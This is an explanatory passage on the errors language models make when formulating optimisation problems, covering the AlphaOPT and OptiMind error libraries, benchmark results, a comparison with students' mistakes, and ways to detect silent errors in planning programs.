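Kong and colleagues name two main difficulties in the largest group. One is coupling, where a decision depends on other variables or on an earlier stage, as when the workshop can make chairs only if it sets up the line. The other is balance across a whole system, such as the paint shop's stock from week to week or the flow of water through a network. Each difficulty involves both variables and constraints. Production planning, for example, includes lessons on variables indexed by time and on stock balances. The library therefore can't show whether language models make more errors in variables or in constraints.

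In the general group, the most common narrow labels concern bounds on variables, the choice between whole numbers and fractions, and redundant auxiliary variables. Redundant variables are usually harmless, like the variable p for profit in the earlier workshop example. The units label covers both inconsistent units and the size of M. Other big-M lessons appear under on/off conditions and two labels for fixed charges, so no single label's share measures how common big-M errors are.

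The number of lessons is a poor guide to the number of errors. If GPT-4o omitted a stock balance in 30 problems and misused one solver function once, the library might contain one lesson about each. The system also learns only from programs that return a wrong value. If the workshop program omitted the contract, it would still return the correct profit of 220 and produce no lesson. If the system had no correct program for comparison, it could adopt this incomplete program as its standard, although its instructions tell the language model not to distort a formulation just to match the correct value.

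### When a lesson causes a new error

With the library, AlphaOPT correctly solved 91.8% of the 403 problems in OptiBench, which it had not trained on, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt solved 72.7%. Part of the gain may come from working in a more structured way, since the ORThought method scored 84.4% with the same language model and no library. On the 92 logistics problems in LogiOR, accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 51.1%, a gain of about four problems. Kong and colleagues explain that LogiOR combines routing, timing and capacity rules, while most of the library's lessons concern simpler problems without a time dimension.

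In the same study, about half the lessons that GPT-4o used prevented an error, excluding problems it solved both with and without the library. But lessons about fixed charges in facility location introduced a new error in 70% of cases, often because GPT-4o added big-M constraints to problems with no on/off decision.

Lessons about bounds sometimes led GPT-4o to invent upper limits. For example, if it limited the workshop to three tables, the solver would return two tables and five chairs, for a profit of 200 instead of 220. Advice meant to keep the model from leaving out a limit can lead it to add a false one, which is harder to notice.

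According to another lesson, solvers do not accept strict inequalities, but the limit can be shifted by 1 instead. That works for whole numbers, because "fewer than five chairs" means at most four. For a quantity that can be fractional, such as litres of varnish, changing "less than 5" to "at most 4" excludes plans that the text allows.

### OptiMind's lists of typical errors

Chen and colleagues, who introduced OptiMind in September 2025, relied more on human judgement. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, write programs for training problems in 53 classes, such as routing and facility location. Where the result differed from the recorded answer, optimisation experts decided whether the language model or the answer was wrong. If the language model was wrong, they briefly summarised the error and wrote a rule for avoiding it. A stronger language model produced a second set of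 rules by proposing candidates and keeping those that improved accuracy in tests. The complete library has about 200 rules, roughly four per class.

The experts' check matters because many of the recorded answers were unreliable. When Chen and colleagues regenerated the answers to one collection of 2,700 training problems, 602 differed from the originals. A system trained to match the original answers could have learned to avoid correct formulations.

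The typical errors in the lists include:

- omitting capacity or linking constraints in facility location and production planning
- requiring whole numbers when the text allows fractions
- swapping the signs of inflows and outflows in network and stock balances
- applying a rule against separate loops to the starting point of a route

The last error usually gives a warning, because it leaves no feasible complete tour. A common way to prevent separate loops is to number the stops and require each stop to have a higher number than the one before. If the rule also covers the starting point, the van can never return there, because the start would need a higher number than the final stop.

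Swapped signs don't always cause a solver error. If the paint shop's stock balance subtracts production and adds use, the solver returns a plan to make 13 litres in the first week and none in the second, at a reported cost of 53 instead of 45. With its opening stock of 5 litres, the shop would have only 18 of the 20 litres it needs.

Chen and colleagues also describe a MAMO problem about moving medicines between regions. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly assumed that shipping medicine between two regions with a surplus could only add to the cost. If the direct route to a region in need costs 10 per unit, and each of the two legs through another surplus region costs 3, the indirect route costs 6. A program that forbids the indirect route returns a workable plan that costs more than necessary. When GPT-OSS-20B received the list for this class of problem, it allowed indirect routes but still handled the surplus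 stock wrongly.

### How much the lists help

The table shows the percentage of correct first attempts, without and then with the experts' lists. OptiMind-RL is GPT-OSS-20B after further training by Chen and colleagues. OptMATH here is a benchmark of linear problems.

| Language model | IndustryOR | MAMO, complex set | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.2, then 68.3 | 65.0, then 75.9 | 66.7, then 73.3 |
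| OptiMind-RL | 72.0, then 75.8 | 85.4, then 90.0 | 75.7, then 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.6, then 48.1 | 41.9, then 59.5 | 44.7, then 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7, then 83.6 | 87.9, then 92.6 | 81.8, then 81.4 |

The experts based the lists on GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes, yet Qwen3.5-9B, from a different developer, improved more. This suggests that the two language models share some typical errors. GPT-5 clearly improved only on MAMO, and its other changes are smaller than the usual variation between runs.

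The same team corrected these benchmarks, so the lists might have taught the language models only the team's own conventions. This is less likely because the lists also raised GPT-5's accuracy by 16 and 20 points on two versions of the complex MAMO set that other researchers had corrected. But SIRL, a specially trained language model, scored lower with the lists on three of the five independently corrected versions and higher on the other two.

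The lists written by a language model were riskier. They had been tuned to GPT-OSS-20B, and they cut GPT-5's first-attempt accuracy on IndustryOR from 82.7% to 65.7%.

A language model can also find some of the errors that the lists prevent by reviewing its own results. On MAMO, the experts' lists raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 10.8 points on the first attempt but by only 2.7 points after five rounds of review. On OptMATH, the gain shrank only from 6.6 points to 5.9. In one IndustryOR problem, the solver returned an optimal plan with more stock than the warehouse could hold. The language model detected this in the output and corrected a reversed inequality.

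Like AlphaOPT's library, the lists are drawn from programs that gave wrong values, so they miss errors in programs whose answers match the reference. Chen and colleagues checked 30 of OptiMind-RL's matching outputs and found all of them correct. A high rate of hidden errors is therefore unlikely for this model, but if one in 20 matching outputs were faulty, a sample of 30 would still contain no faulty ones about a fifth of the time.

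### Errors in engineering students' programs

People also find it hard to turn a written problem into a linear program. Researchers gave college engineering students tasks modelled on introductory textbooks and sorted the students' errors into four types: decision variables, relationships between variables, notation and form.

The first two types have clear counterparts in programs written by language models. Li and colleagues' experts found variable errors more often than any other kind, and both AlphaOPT's library and OptiMind's lists include many failures to relate variables correctly. The reversal error, well known from algebra teaching, illustrates the second type. Suppose the workshop must make at least twice as many tables as chairs. The correct constraint is x ≥ 2y, but someone who follows the order of the words may write 2x ≥ y. The solver then returns four tables and four chairs,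 which breaks the rule, instead of seven tables.

A student can write an ill-formed expression on paper and carry on, but a language model's code has to run, so the software rejects many such mistakes. The classification of students' errors has no separate type for errors in the objective, wrong numbers or code that departs from the mathematics, all of which appear in classifications of language models' errors. Textbook exercises also don't test whether someone can place hundreds of costs correctly, which GPT-5 nano failed to do on large transport problems.

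The overlap does not point to a shared cause, because every linear program consists of variables and relationships between them, and almost any classification of errors will include both. Language models may still have learned some mistakes from human writing, or certain wordings may cause errors by both people and models. To find out, researchers would have to give people and models the same problems and see whether the same sentences led to the same errors.

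### Why companies rarely report silent errors

As of October 2026, no company or public body appears to have published a first-hand account of using a faulty linear or integer program written by a language model. This doesn't show that such programs are rare or harmless, because errors that cause no visible failure are unlikely to be reported.

A restriction may never be noticed, because its plan works. For example, with M = 2 in the set-up link, the workshop earns 210 and the manager has no reason to suspect that 220 was possible.

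Staff are more likely to notice a relaxation, but they may work around it. A foreman who receives a plan for two tables and seven chairs will run out of hours and make fewer chairs. The production record then shows the change in output but not its cause, the missing labour constraint. Even if someone investigates, late deliveries, absent workers or a poor forecast could explain the shortfall just as well. To prove that the formulation was at fault, the firm needs a correct one, which it may not have.

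The language model's errors can also be hard to isolate. If a specialist edits a draft before the firm uses it, the corrections look like ordinary revisions, and the specialist is partly responsible for any errors that remain. Firms have commercial reasons to keep their planning models and mistakes private.

An internal error log would therefore misrepresent how common each kind of fault is. Suppose 100 faulty programs include 50 that produce no plan, 25 that recommend unworkable plans and 25 that recommend workable but wasteful plans. If staff record all of the first kind, 15 of the second and one of the third, the log contains 66 errors. Programs that waste money make up a quarter of the faults but less than 2% of the log.

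### Advice from solver makers

The solver makers' advice described earlier applies whether a person or a language model wrote the program. Gurobi's suggestion to fix the variables at a known plan is especially useful for finding restrictions. If the workshop made four tables and four chairs last month, a program with M = 2 becomes infeasible when the user enters that plan. The check misses the error if the workshop has never made more than two chairs, because every past plan then satisfies the faulty constraint.

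For relaxations, a user can instead check the new plan against the written rules, for example by adding up the hours of labour. This check cannot find a rule that the text leaves out, so someone who knows the business still has to review the plan.
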